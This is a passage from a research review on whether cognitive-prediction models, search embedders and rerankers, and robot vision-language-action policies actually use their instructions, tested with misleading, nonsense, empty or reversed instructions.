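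The order to answer J leaves the same record of choices in place. Once the participant presses another key, the transcript shows someone who was told to answer J and did not. Because "you" in these transcripts means the participant, a careful reader could conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. The best way to predict the next choice would then be to follow the apparent pattern in the participant's earlier choices. On the judgement task, the answers are numbers, so J would never have been right.

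Centaur would also score badly if it followed the instruction. If it gave J a probability of 99% on every trial and the participant pressed J half the time, its average score would be 2.31, far worse than guessing between two keys. Centaur's scores therefore rule out that it followed the instruction consistently and confidently, though the instruction might still have made J a little more likely on each trial. Comparing the misleading instruction with no instruction would help to measure that effect, but Liu and Ding report tests only against the original prompt, Llama and the cognitive models.

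Centaur's training also did little to make it follow instructions. It started as a base model without ordinary instruction tuning, and fine-tuning rewarded it for matching what participants did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that because Centaur was trained to match human responses, its close fit to them is unsurprising and does not show that it works as a mind does.

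The J test shows that Centaur is not a general instruction follower. If someone uses it to simulate a new experiment, changing the instructions may not change its predictions appropriately. This matters in practice because Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to try out experimental designs before recruiting people. But failing to follow an instruction does not prove that a model cannot understand it, especially when the model is meant to predict someone else's behavior.

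A fairer test would use instructions that change what people do. Researchers could ask one group to win as many points as possible from a set of slot machines and another to lose as many as possible, then swap the two instructions in Centaur's prompts. The first trial would be especially informative, because the participant's choices would not yet have revealed a goal. Liu and Ding's scores cover whole sessions, so they cannot show whether the instruction to always answer J had more effect at the start.

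Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. A commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple experimental manipulations or absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. If absurd instructions make Centaur behave implausibly, it cannot be ignoring its instructions altogether.

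Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the instruction tests.

### Separating the instruction from the rest of the prompt

To find out which parts of the prompt these models use, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Size made little difference on the experiments in the training data, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur if fine-tuning adjusted enough of its parameters.

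Oh and Gobet then divided the prompt into four channels: the instruction, the stimuli (what the participant saw), the feedback after each choice, and the earlier choices. If Centaur's shortcut fully explained its predictions, the model would need only the earlier choices to predict the next one. In a weaker version of this idea, the model also uses the layout of the trials but not their content. To test this, they kept the layout and replaced the details with placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points".

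They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

*information kept = (ln k − score with the altered prompt) ÷ (ln k − score with the full prompt)*

A value of 1 means the change did no harm, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing. For example, removing the instruction from the task with several rewards raised Centaur's score from 0.57 to 0.66, where lower is better. Guessing scores 1.10, so Centaur kept 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 83%, of the information.

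Oh and Gobet report averages for eight of their models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) over 27 experiments. The last two columns apply the same formula to the scores they published for Centaur itself. Those scores are rounded, so the results are approximate.

| Prompt | Eight smaller models, mean | Centaur, mean | Centaur, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No instruction | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
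| Minimal instruction, details of stimuli and feedback hidden | −0.12 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Minimal instruction and choices only | −0.26 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the instruction, the smaller models lost 16% of the information on average, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that the instruction adds little. Hiding the details of the stimuli and feedback caused a much larger loss. The prompt still had the same layout and included every earlier choice, so these alone can't explain the models' accuracy.

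The two findings are compatible because the details give the model facts about each trial, such as which tree the participant saw, and also reveal which experiment it is. The instruction then adds little, as the information bound in the previous section would suggest.

The negative averages exaggerate the damage, however. In a typical experiment, as measured by the median, Centaur kept about half of the information when the details were hidden. Five experiments with very low values pull the mean below zero. In the most extreme, where people learn which symbols bring rewards, Centaur's score went from 0.50 to 2.07. Leaving out this experiment raises the mean from about −0.2 to just above zero.

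These extreme values probably arose because hiding the details also hid the available options. Three of the five experiments are versions of the two-step task, where participants choose a spaceship and then an alien, and the prompt lists the pair on offer each time. Oh and Gobet's figure for guessing, 0.69, assumes a choice between two known options. Without that information, a model has to spread its guesses over more keys and will score worse. The score of 2.07 in the symbol experiment is almost exactly what guessing among eight options would give. Missing options caused a similar problem in Sun and colleagues' nonsense prompts for Flan-T5.

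This weakens the claim that the models fell below chance, but not the argument that they use more than choice history. Without the details, Centaur fell exactly to chance on tree planting, and its score rose from 0.06 to 0.74 on a task where people compare products using expert ratings. Both tasks had only two options throughout. Other experiments fit the shortcut explanation much better. In a gambling task with four decks of cards, Centaur kept almost 90% of the information when it saw only the choices and the permitted responses. How much it relies on earlier choices therefore varies a lot between tasks, and four experiments were too few to show this.

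Oh and Gobet say in their abstract that masking the details destroys 75.7% of learned information. In the paper itself, the figure means that 75.7% of the total drop from the full prompt to choices only occurs at this step.

### Where the instruction mattered

The instruction's average effect is small, but its effect on some tasks is large. When people could sample two lotteries before choosing one, removing the instruction worsened Centaur's score from 0.47 to 0.95. The score recovered to 0.54 when the prompt included a minimal list of permitted responses, even though the details of the trials were hidden. The effect was smaller in the card-gambling task, where the corresponding scores were 0.91, 1.08 and 0.97.

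The list of responses may have been the most useful part of the original instruction in these cases, much as Yin and colleagues found with label information in task definitions. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model given complete trials without their instruction may instead mistake them for trials from another task. Restoring only the list of responses, with the details intact, would help distinguish these explanations.

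Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The order made almost no difference when people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, where each trial is independent. It did matter when people chose between money now and money later, where each offer depended on their previous answer. The fine-tuned models had evidently learned more than a general habit of following recent choices, though this is based on only two experiments.

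All these tests altered the prompts of models trained on complete ones, so unfamiliar text may account for some of the losses. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) distinguishes altering prompts from retraining a model on choices alone, which measures how much the choices can predict once the model has learned to use nothing else. The study also uses artificial participants that follow known rules, which makes it possible to check whether removing information changes the model's predictions in the same way it changes the rule's.

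### Experiments outside the training data

Centaur should rely more on the instruction in an experiment it has never seen. Binz and colleagues tested three kinds of novelty. They compared Centaur with the untuned Llama and, where they could, with a cognitive model fitted to the most similar training experiment.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
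| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur did best each time. The first two experiments closely resemble training tasks, so Centaur may have applied familiar patterns without relying much on the instruction. Logical reasoning was a new subject, so Centaur's lead over Llama there is better evidence of broad transfer. Centaur also had a lower score than Llama on six further experiments, though one of the differences was not significant.

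Oh and Gobet's results on 18 newer experiments are more mixed. Centaur averaged 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the best untuned model they tested, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. Only three of their own fourteen fine-tuned models beat that untuned model, whereas all fourteen had beaten it on the training experiments. Larger models did clearly better on the new experiments, which showed differences in ability that were not visible in the similar scores on familiar ones.

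Simulation is a harder test because the model has to produce the choices itself, without a record of human choices to rely on. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tried this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants have to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur was less accurate than people and kept using old rules more often. A specialised model predicted human choices better than Centaur did. Centaur struggled to reproduce human behaviour even on tasks from its training data. In some runs of a task where the better option changes partway through, it never adapted. This fits the idea that much of Centaur's accuracy depends on the record of human choices, but the failures could also come from poor learning within the task.

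Nobody seems to have repeated the instruction tests on experiments outside Psych-101. The models had trained on other participants doing Liu and Ding's four tasks and the 27 in Oh and Gobet's analysis. The instruction may therefore have had a small effect mainly because the experiments were recognisable without it, so these tests may not show how Centaur would respond to an instruction it needed.

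## Search models given the wrong instruction, or none

A search model often needs its instruction because the query alone can be unclear about what the person wants to find. Asai, Schick and colleagues (2022), in *Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions*, give the example of the query "implementing batch normalization in Python". The person might want an explanation, a similar question from a forum, or the code itself. A model that ignores a request for code is likely to return the wrong kind of document. Most tests cannot reveal this failure because they use collections that contain only one kind of document.

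### How an instruction can change a ranking

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training moves the vectors of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, close to each other. To search, the model compares the query's vector with the stored vector of every document and ranks the documents by similarity. The instruction usually goes in front of the query only, so one set of document vectors can serve many kinds of search:

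*score(document) = v(instruction + query) · v(document)*

The instruction can therefore affect the ranking only by moving the query's vector. The order of two documents, *a* and *b*, depends on the difference between their scores:

*score(a) − score(b) = v(instruction + query) · (v(a) − v(b))*

If the instruction equally raises the scores of a piece of code and an explanation on the same topic, their order stays the same. For the code to overtake the explanation, the instruction has to move the query's vector more towards the code than towards the explanation.

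A reranker instead reads the instruction, the query and one document together and produces a relevance score. It can check the document against each condition in the instruction, but it is too slow to run on millions of documents, so it usually reorders the 100 or so that a faster method has found. An ordinary language model can do this job by labeling each document "Relevant" or "Irrelevant".

Two scores recur below. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the model ranks the right document first. nDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the model's first ten results, and a perfect ranking scores 1 (or 100).

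### Fine-tuning a reranker with one fixed instruction

Developers often fine-tune a reranker with the same instruction in every example. Choi studied how this affects sensitivity to wording, measured as the standard deviation of the score across paraphrases of the instruction. The main task came from MS MARCO, a collection of web queries and passages. The training data had 5,000 queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. In the test, the model reranked 100 passages per query by how much more likely it was to output "Relevant" than "Irrelevant".

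Choi compared three training instructions. The shortest asks whether the passage answers the query. The other two add that a passage that merely shares the query's topic is irrelevant, and one of them defines relevance in particular detail. GPT-5.5 drafted the ten test instructions as paraphrases, and Choi screened them. None was identical to a training instruction.

The models were three sizes of Qwen3, plus Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, all with ordinary instruction tuning already. The table shows results before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the shortest or the most detailed instruction, averaged over three runs.

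| Model | Mean nDCG@10: before | Short | Detailed | Sensitivity: before | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2 9B | – | – | – | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | – | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

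Fine-tuning made the two smaller Qwen3 models 54% to 71% less sensitive to the instruction, mainly because scores rose most with the instructions that had worked worst. After the smallest model was trained on the short instruction, its score with a one-line question about whether the passage answers the query rose from 0.20 to 0.48. Its score with the test instruction that had worked best before training rose only from 0.48 to 0.54.

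For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, neither change in sensitivity was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions was distinguishable (0.0103, 95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173) and had the same direction in all three runs. The third training instruction differed from the short one by almost the same amount. Gemma showed a weaker difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral showed none.

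After training on the detailed definition, the largest Qwen3 did worse than before on two of the ten test instructions, including the one-line question. It may have come to rely on the definition. But the training instructions differ in length as well as detail, so the experiment cannot identify the cause.

Lower sensitivity has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have taught the models that the ten paraphrases mean the same thing, or the models may have learned the task from 10,000 examples and stopped needing an instruction. The second is plausible because the instruction never changed during training, and because after sixteen examples T0++ did about as well with an irrelevant sentence as with a proper question. Choi did not test wrong or empty instructions. If the second explanation is right, a fine-tuned model should still judge relevance when its instruction is random characters.

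Choi also tested whether it matters how the model's answer is read, using ESCI, a set of Amazon shopping searches. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had to decide whether a product was exactly what the shopper wanted. Choi fine-tuned it with either the first or the last of ten instructions, then tested it on all ten. In one version the model wrote its answer freely, and in the other Choi took whichever of the two labels the model gave the higher probability.

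| Reading of the output | Sensitivity before | Trained on first instruction | Trained on last instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| More probable label | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning seemed to make the model more sensitive when it was tested with free writing, but not when it was tested by comparing probabilities. Average accuracy rose from about 66% to 67% with both methods.

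This evidence is much weaker than the MS MARCO results. Choi gives no confidence intervals. The accuracies before fine-tuning are all multiples of 1/600, so the test probably used 600 query-product pairs, and the rise from 0.0121 to 0.0141 would then equal about one pair. Unlike in the MS MARCO test, the ten test instructions included the training instruction. Each fine-tuned model did best with its own training instruction, scoring about 1.4 points more than the other model did with the same wording, so familiarity accounts for some of the spread.

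### Wrong and missing instructions

Asai and colleagues tested wrong and missing instructions on TART-full, an early reranker they trained on 37 datasets with an average of 3.5 handwritten instructions each. The table shows TART-full's nDCG@10 on three tasks outside the training data.

| Task | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find scientific evidence about a claim | 75.7 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
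| Find a counter-argument | 50.6 | 47.3 | 39.8 |
| Find an argument on a debate question | 29.6 | 26.7 | 22.1 |

Asai and colleagues conclude that irrelevant instructions make the results worse. Irrelevant instructions lowered scores by two or three points, but removing the instruction lowered them by seven to eleven. Much of the larger drop probably occurred because the model wasn't trained on queries without instructions. Over nine datasets, TART-full averaged 36.2 when tested without instructions, while a version trained and tested without them averaged 41.1.

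The wrong instructions could also do little harm. They specified a Wikipedia paragraph, but the model could not have returned one in the first task, for example, because that task's collection contains only scientific papers.

Asai and colleagues therefore also merged the documents from six tasks with a large set of Wikipedia passages. On this mixed collection, TART-full scored 59.1 with instructions, and the version trained and tested without them scored 43.3. On the nine separate collections, the scores were 44.1 and 41.1. The biggest gap was on finding a reworded version of a question, where the scores were 90.5 and 34.5. Without an instruction, a model trained mostly to answer questions will probably return an answer rather than a reworded question. A collection with only one kind of document, like a list of permitted labels, already supplies much of the information in the instruction.

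TART's instructions mostly name a type of document. *FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested much more detailed ones, written for professional assessors at a long-running series of US search evaluations. One covers the Channel Tunnel's effect on British life and excludes documents about construction costs. Annotators added conditions to the instructions so that about half of the relevant documents no longer qualified. A model that follows the new instruction should rank those documents lower than before.

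The measure, called p-MRR, compares a document's old rank *r* with its new rank *r′*:

*if the document falls: 1 − r/r′*

*if the document rises: r′/r − 1*

Falling from first to second place scores 0.5, while falling from 99th to 100th scores 0.01. The published figures are average scores multiplied by 100, and zero means no overall response to the change.

Most of the search models scored slightly below zero, including several that were trained with instructions. TART's embedding version scored −5.0 and one of its rerankers +1.4. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model with no search training, scored +10.1, and reached +12.2 after fine-tuning on about 1,800 examples with long instructions. Whether a model is used for embedding or reranking also seems to matter. GritLM scored 0.0 as an embedding model and +6.0 as a reranker, although its overall rankings were much worse as a reranker.

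Weller and colleagues suggest that search models treat an instruction as a source of extra keywords. When they replaced the usual short instructions with a few keywords, most scores on three standard datasets changed by about a point or less. Newer embedding models do somewhat better on the FollowIR test. *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of +5.1 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and +5.6 for EmbeddingGemma, so these models respond in the right direction, but weakly.

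A search model can rank documents well without responding well to its instruction. In *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (2026), GritLM ranked documents about as well with a generic instruction as with one naming the relevant aspect of the query, but its p-MRR, a measure of instruction following, was close to zero with the generic one.

Embedding models can also sort texts into groups, and an instruction can specify what the texts in each group should have in common. In *Answer is All You Need*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten correct, ten implicit and ten incorrect instructions for each of several clustering tasks. A model that follows instructions should produce better groups with the correct and implicit instructions than with the incorrect ones. This gap was larger for InBedder, the model they proposed, than for Llama-2-7B-chat or Instructor,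 the embedding model from *One Embedder, Any Task*.

InBedder treats the instruction as a question about the text and builds the vector from the expected answer. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" get similar vectors if the question is whether the writer loves animals, and different ones if the question is which animals the writer loves. On three tests where the right grouping or comparison depends on the instruction, the Llama-2 version of InBedder averaged 58.8 and Instructor averaged 27.6. E5, an embedding model that received no instruction, averaged 26.8.

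### Random keystrokes and paraphrased queries

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight embedding models that were newer or still widely used, with 300 million to 8 billion parameters. The models had to find answers to science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset and, in a separate task, translations of English sentences from Tatoeba in eight languages. The researchers tried 47 instructions on the science questions and 51 on the translations. These included correct instructions, requests for clustering or sentiment analysis, and strings such as "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm".

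Seven of the 47 instructions were relevant to finding answers. Depending on the model, between one and four of these were among the seven highest-scoring instructions, compared with about one expected by chance. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the better models on this task, a string of random keystrokes was also among the best instructions. Relevant instructions scored higher as a group for seven of the eight models, but unrelated ones often matched them.

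An instruction's wording can still affect scores a great deal. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six small embedding models on 11 datasets with about 40 suitable instructions for each. The standard deviation was typically 2% to 6% of the mean score, but reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and dataset. The lowest-ranked model came first when it had its best instructions and the others had their worst. A model can therefore be very sensitive to an instruction's wording without responding to its meaning. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, similarly found that prompts changed a model's sentence vectors, but could not conclude that relevant prompts improved them.

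Myntti and colleagues found a likely reason why useless instructions can work. They measured how far each instruction moved the query's vector. On the science questions, instructions that moved it less scored higher for seven of the eight models, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.85. A question's vector is often already closer to its own answer than to the answers to other questions, so an instruction that barely moves it does no harm.

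This works only if the collection contains nothing closer to the question than its answer. Myntti and colleagues therefore added a paraphrase of each query, written by GPT-5.4-mini, as a distractor. A model asked for an answer should not return a paraphrase of the question, and a model asked for a German translation should not return another English sentence. The table gives the highest recall@1 that any instruction achieved (in any language, for translation), before and after the distractors were added.

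| Model | Science questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 0.032 → 0.001 | 0.987 → 0.471 |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 0.214 → 0.062 | 0.998 → 0.626 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 0.019 → 0.005 | 0.725 → 0.250 |
| Multilingual-E5-large-instruct | 0.074 → 0.007 | 0.994 → 0.954 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 0.106 → 0.007 | 0.988 → 0.956 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.149 → 0.005 | 0.992 → 0.671 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.059 → 0.007 | 0.977 → 0.500 |
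| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.112 → 0.038 | 0.994 → 0.529 |

The translation results are more informative than the science results, because most models could hardly do the science task in the first place. On translation, six models lost more than 30% of their score, even with the best of 51 instructions. The other two lost about four points or less, so an embedding model can learn to pass the test.

Myntti and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation may overestimate how sensitive models are to instructions. If a benchmark's collection contains only answers, a model can score well even if it ignores an instruction to find answers. Ignoring the instruction will do little harm in a collection of encyclopedia articles, but it matters more in a forum, where many people ask the same question in different words.

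### Why a model can ignore a fixed instruction

Embedding models usually learn by contrast, with training that raises the score of the right document for each query and lowers the scores of some wrong ones. According to Weller and colleagues, most search models trained with instructions had roughly one instruction per dataset. Suppose that every question in a dataset comes with an instruction to find a Wikipedia passage that answers it, and that all the wrong documents are Wikipedia passages too. The model can then find the right passage by its topic, without using the instruction. This is another example of the information bound, since the query and the candidates already identify the task.

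A better training set makes the same document right under one instruction and wrong under another. Take one query and two documents, *a* and *b*, where *a* is right half the time and *b* the other half, depending on the instruction. A model that ignores the instruction has to give *a* the same probability, *p*, every time. Its average loss is

*−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.69*

which is no better than guessing. If the instruction never changes and *a* is always right, the same model can bring its loss close to zero.

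Zeng and colleagues built training data on this principle. They started with examples where one document satisfied the instruction and another matched only the topic. A language model then wrote a second instruction that reversed which document was right. Replacing half of the 480,000 training examples with reversed ones raised a 305-million-parameter model's p-MRR on FollowIR from 5.2 to 7.6. The model's general ranking score fell from 21.3 to 19.7, perhaps because the training data had fewer distinct queries and documents.

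Zeng and colleagues trained a search model on 440,000 examples with instructions and the same number without. On a test with conditions about document length, the model had a p-MRR of −23.2, which means it tended to move documents the wrong way in its rankings. When they used reversed examples in place of the ones without instructions, the model scored +31.9.

Myntti and colleagues applied a similar remedy to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and used each question twice. The correct result was the passage when the instruction was to find passages that answer the question, and a paraphrase of the question when the instruction was to find equivalent questions. In half of the training examples, the incorrect documents included the one that was correct under the other instruction. They trained a second model in the same way on translations.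 The table shows recall@1.

| | SQuAD | SQuAD with paraphrases | Translation | Translation with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.724 | 0.014 | 0.844 | 0.102 |
| After | 0.706 | 0.470 | 0.837 | 0.569 |

The models performed much better with distractors and almost as well as before without them. Their average scores on other embedding tasks also changed little. When Myntti and colleagues repeated the training without the contrasting documents, performance with distractors did not improve, so additional training on the task cannot explain the gain.

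The improvement did not carry over well to a new dataset. On the science questions with paraphrases, the SQuAD-trained model's recall@1 rose only from 0.000 to 0.003, though it was just 0.051 even without the paraphrases. On SQuAD, recall@1 with paraphrases also rose by 0.33 for the instruction "Find documents related to the topic", which a paraphrased question arguably satisfies, so the model may partly have learned to prefer passages unless the instruction clearly asks for questions. A harder test would ask for a third kind of document that the model never had to find in training, such as a summary or a counter-argument that matches the same query.

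## Robot policies given nonsense text or another task's command

A robot can succeed without using its instruction, just as a search model can when its collection contains only answers. If every training scene with a bottle of salad dressing came with the command to put the bottle in a basket, the robot can infer the task from the scene alone. Researchers have tested for this by giving robots random characters, random words, an empty command, or a command to do something else with the objects in view.

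A policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements. Most of the policies in this section are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To make one, developers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration combines a written command, camera images and the movements that completed the task. The VLA receives a command and the current images, outputs the next few movements, then repeats the process with new images. Its score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task.

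### Scrambled words between pictures

*Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* tested four small policies on VIMA-Bench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The instructions mix words with pictures, such as "Put the … on the …" with a picture of an object in each gap. The researchers replaced the words with random characters or random words and left the pictures in place. They also removed the words alone, or the whole instruction.

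The table covers the two policies that received the scene as a list of objects. Policy A processes the instruction through a separate attention step, while policy B processes the instruction and the scene as one sequence. Each cell gives the success rate on familiar tasks with objects in new positions, followed by the rate on new tasks.

| Instruction | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.7 / 48.0 | 80.4 / 49.0 |
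| Random words, pictures kept | 56.7 / 22.9 | 56.7 / 26.4 |
| Random characters, pictures kept | 50.8 / 33.8 | 44.8 / 23.9 |
| Pictures only | 36.3 / 14.8 | 39.0 / 25.9 |
| Nothing | 52.4 / 33.0 | 30.9 / 14.1 |

The researchers expected a sensible policy to perform close to chance when given nonsense, but all four policies stayed above chance. However, the nonsense instructions still showed the robot which objects mattered. Policy A also did better with no instruction than with the pictures alone, so missing information cannot fully explain its drop in performance with pictures alone. All the training instructions began with a word, and the researchers suggest that the policies struggled with instructions that did not.

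These results do not clearly support the idea that new tasks depend more on the instruction than familiar ones do. Random words lowered policy A's score by about 25 points on both familiar and new tasks, which is a proportionally larger drop on new tasks because its score there was lower to begin with. Random characters lowered its score by 32 points on familiar tasks but only 14 on new ones.

The test made it easier to succeed without instructions partly because the robot could make mistakes and try again. When the researchers counted only attempts without mistakes as successes, policy B's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 72.2% with the instruction to 7.0% without it, so most of its success without instructions had come from trial and error. Policy A's rate fell less, from 70.3% to 45.2%.

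Second, the list of objects always had the container first, the object to move second, and any irrelevant objects last. A policy could learn to move the second object on the list without knowing what it was. Shuffling the list roughly halved both policies' scores on familiar tasks, even with the instruction intact, so the order had revealed much of the task.

Policy A needed the instruction more when the tasks themselves changed. In a harder version, the robot had to use objects in unusual ways, such as placing things on an object that is not a container. It succeeded without mistakes 53.1% of the time with the instruction and 15.2% of the time without it.

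### Nonsense and changed targets in LIBERO

Most later experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It has four main suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket, and each task has its own scene. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the bowl and stove are present whether the command is to move the bowl or turn on the stove. The Spatial suite varies the locations of objects, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

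Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same commands, objects and goals as the training tasks. Only the starting positions change, and only slightly, so a policy can score over 90% by remembering what to do in each scene.

Zhou and colleagues gave a robot "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd" in place of the command to put the salad dressing in the basket. The robot still reached for the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements as before. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the bottle's usual place, and when they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. These are single illustrated cases with no success rates, so they show that a policy can behave this way but not how often it does.

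Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, succeeded almost as often on the Object suite with a blank command as with the original one. When they changed the command to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the goal to match, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

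Both results fit a robot that does the same thing regardless of its command. Performing the original task still counted as a success when the command was blank, but the same movements counted as a failure under the new command. The near-zero score is therefore evidence that the robot ignored the new name, even though a large fall in score can look like sensitivity to the instruction.

Fei and colleagues' data do not fully support their broader conclusion that VLAs tend to ignore language completely. Rewording the commands lowered ten policies' scores by an average of 25.3 points. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points, but the original OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, which would not have happened if it ignored its commands.

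### Policies trained without commands

The proposed explanation is that the policy can infer the task from the scene. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a policy with the commands hidden, so that it could learn only from the images. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, this policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with commands. The test scenes closely resembled those in the training data.

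On LIBERO, the policy without commands scored 99.6% on Object, 90.2% on Spatial and 86.0% on Long, compared with 98.8%, 97.8% and 92.0% with commands. On Goal, where the scene does not identify the task, removing the commands lowered success from 97.4% to 9.8%, about what a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

The researchers also trained a policy without commands on recordings of real robots in varied scenes and tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. It almost never succeeded, while the same architecture trained with commands averaged a 55.2% success rate. During training, its prediction error averaged 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with commands. That is more than 60% higher, so the commands probably did carry useful information in the more varied recordings, although the researchers call the two errors comparable.

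These experiments show when a policy can do without a command, which follows from the information bound explained earlier. A policy trained with commands may still have learned to use them even where the scene is enough, so the experiments do not show that it ignores them.

### An empty command at test time

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested policies trained with commands by giving them an empty one. The models included π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA, which has only 450 million parameters. The table gives the success rates with the correct command and with the empty one.

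| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 → 96.0 | 98.0 → 12.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | 97.0 → 0.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 100.0 → 60.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 91.0 → 55.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – |

All four policies tested on Goal failed almost completely, because only the command indicated which task to do. OpenVLA-OFT was one of them, and its 12% success rate on Goal is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' statement that a blank command caused a significant drop only on Long.

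The Object results are more surprising because they cover almost the whole possible range. The policy in *LangForce* scored 99.6% on this suite after training without commands, so the scenes are enough to identify the tasks. Yet π0.5's score fell by 59 points and SmolVLA's fell to zero. Grant and colleagues conclude that policies use language only when they cannot work out the goal from the scene. That describes OpenVLA-OFT well, but π0.5 and SmolVLA evidently needed some text even when the scene was enough.

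These two may have learned to rely on the command as the easier cue, or an empty command may have disrupted them because it was unfamiliar. SmolVLA also failed in all 12 attempts with an empty, one-word or irrelevant prompt, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right command. Another version of SmolVLA, trained on a benchmark called MetaWorld, scored 85% on easy tasks with the command and 82% without it. How much performance drops without the right command therefore depends on the training data as well as the model's design.

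The percentages for π0.5 and SmolVLA come from 500 attempts each, but the software started every attempt at a given task from the same layout. In a separate batch of 50 attempts on Object with no command, π0.5 succeeded 22% of the time. Performance clearly drops, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 *not* to do its task. It did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 when told to do it.

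### Random sentences and other objects

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that nonsense commands can make robot policies fail much more often. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They replaced either the object names in the command with random nouns or the whole command with an unrelated sentence. On Object, they also asked for another item that the robot could see and reach. The table shows how often each policy completed the *original* task.

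| Policy | Object: original | Random nouns | Random sentence | Another object named | Goal: original | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 | 90.9 | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 61.4 | 12.0 |

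Random sentences lowered success for all four policies on every LIBERO suite and on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. LingBot-VA's success rate halved even on the Object suite, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. These results are good evidence against the claim that vision-language-action models (VLAs) ignore their commands altogether.

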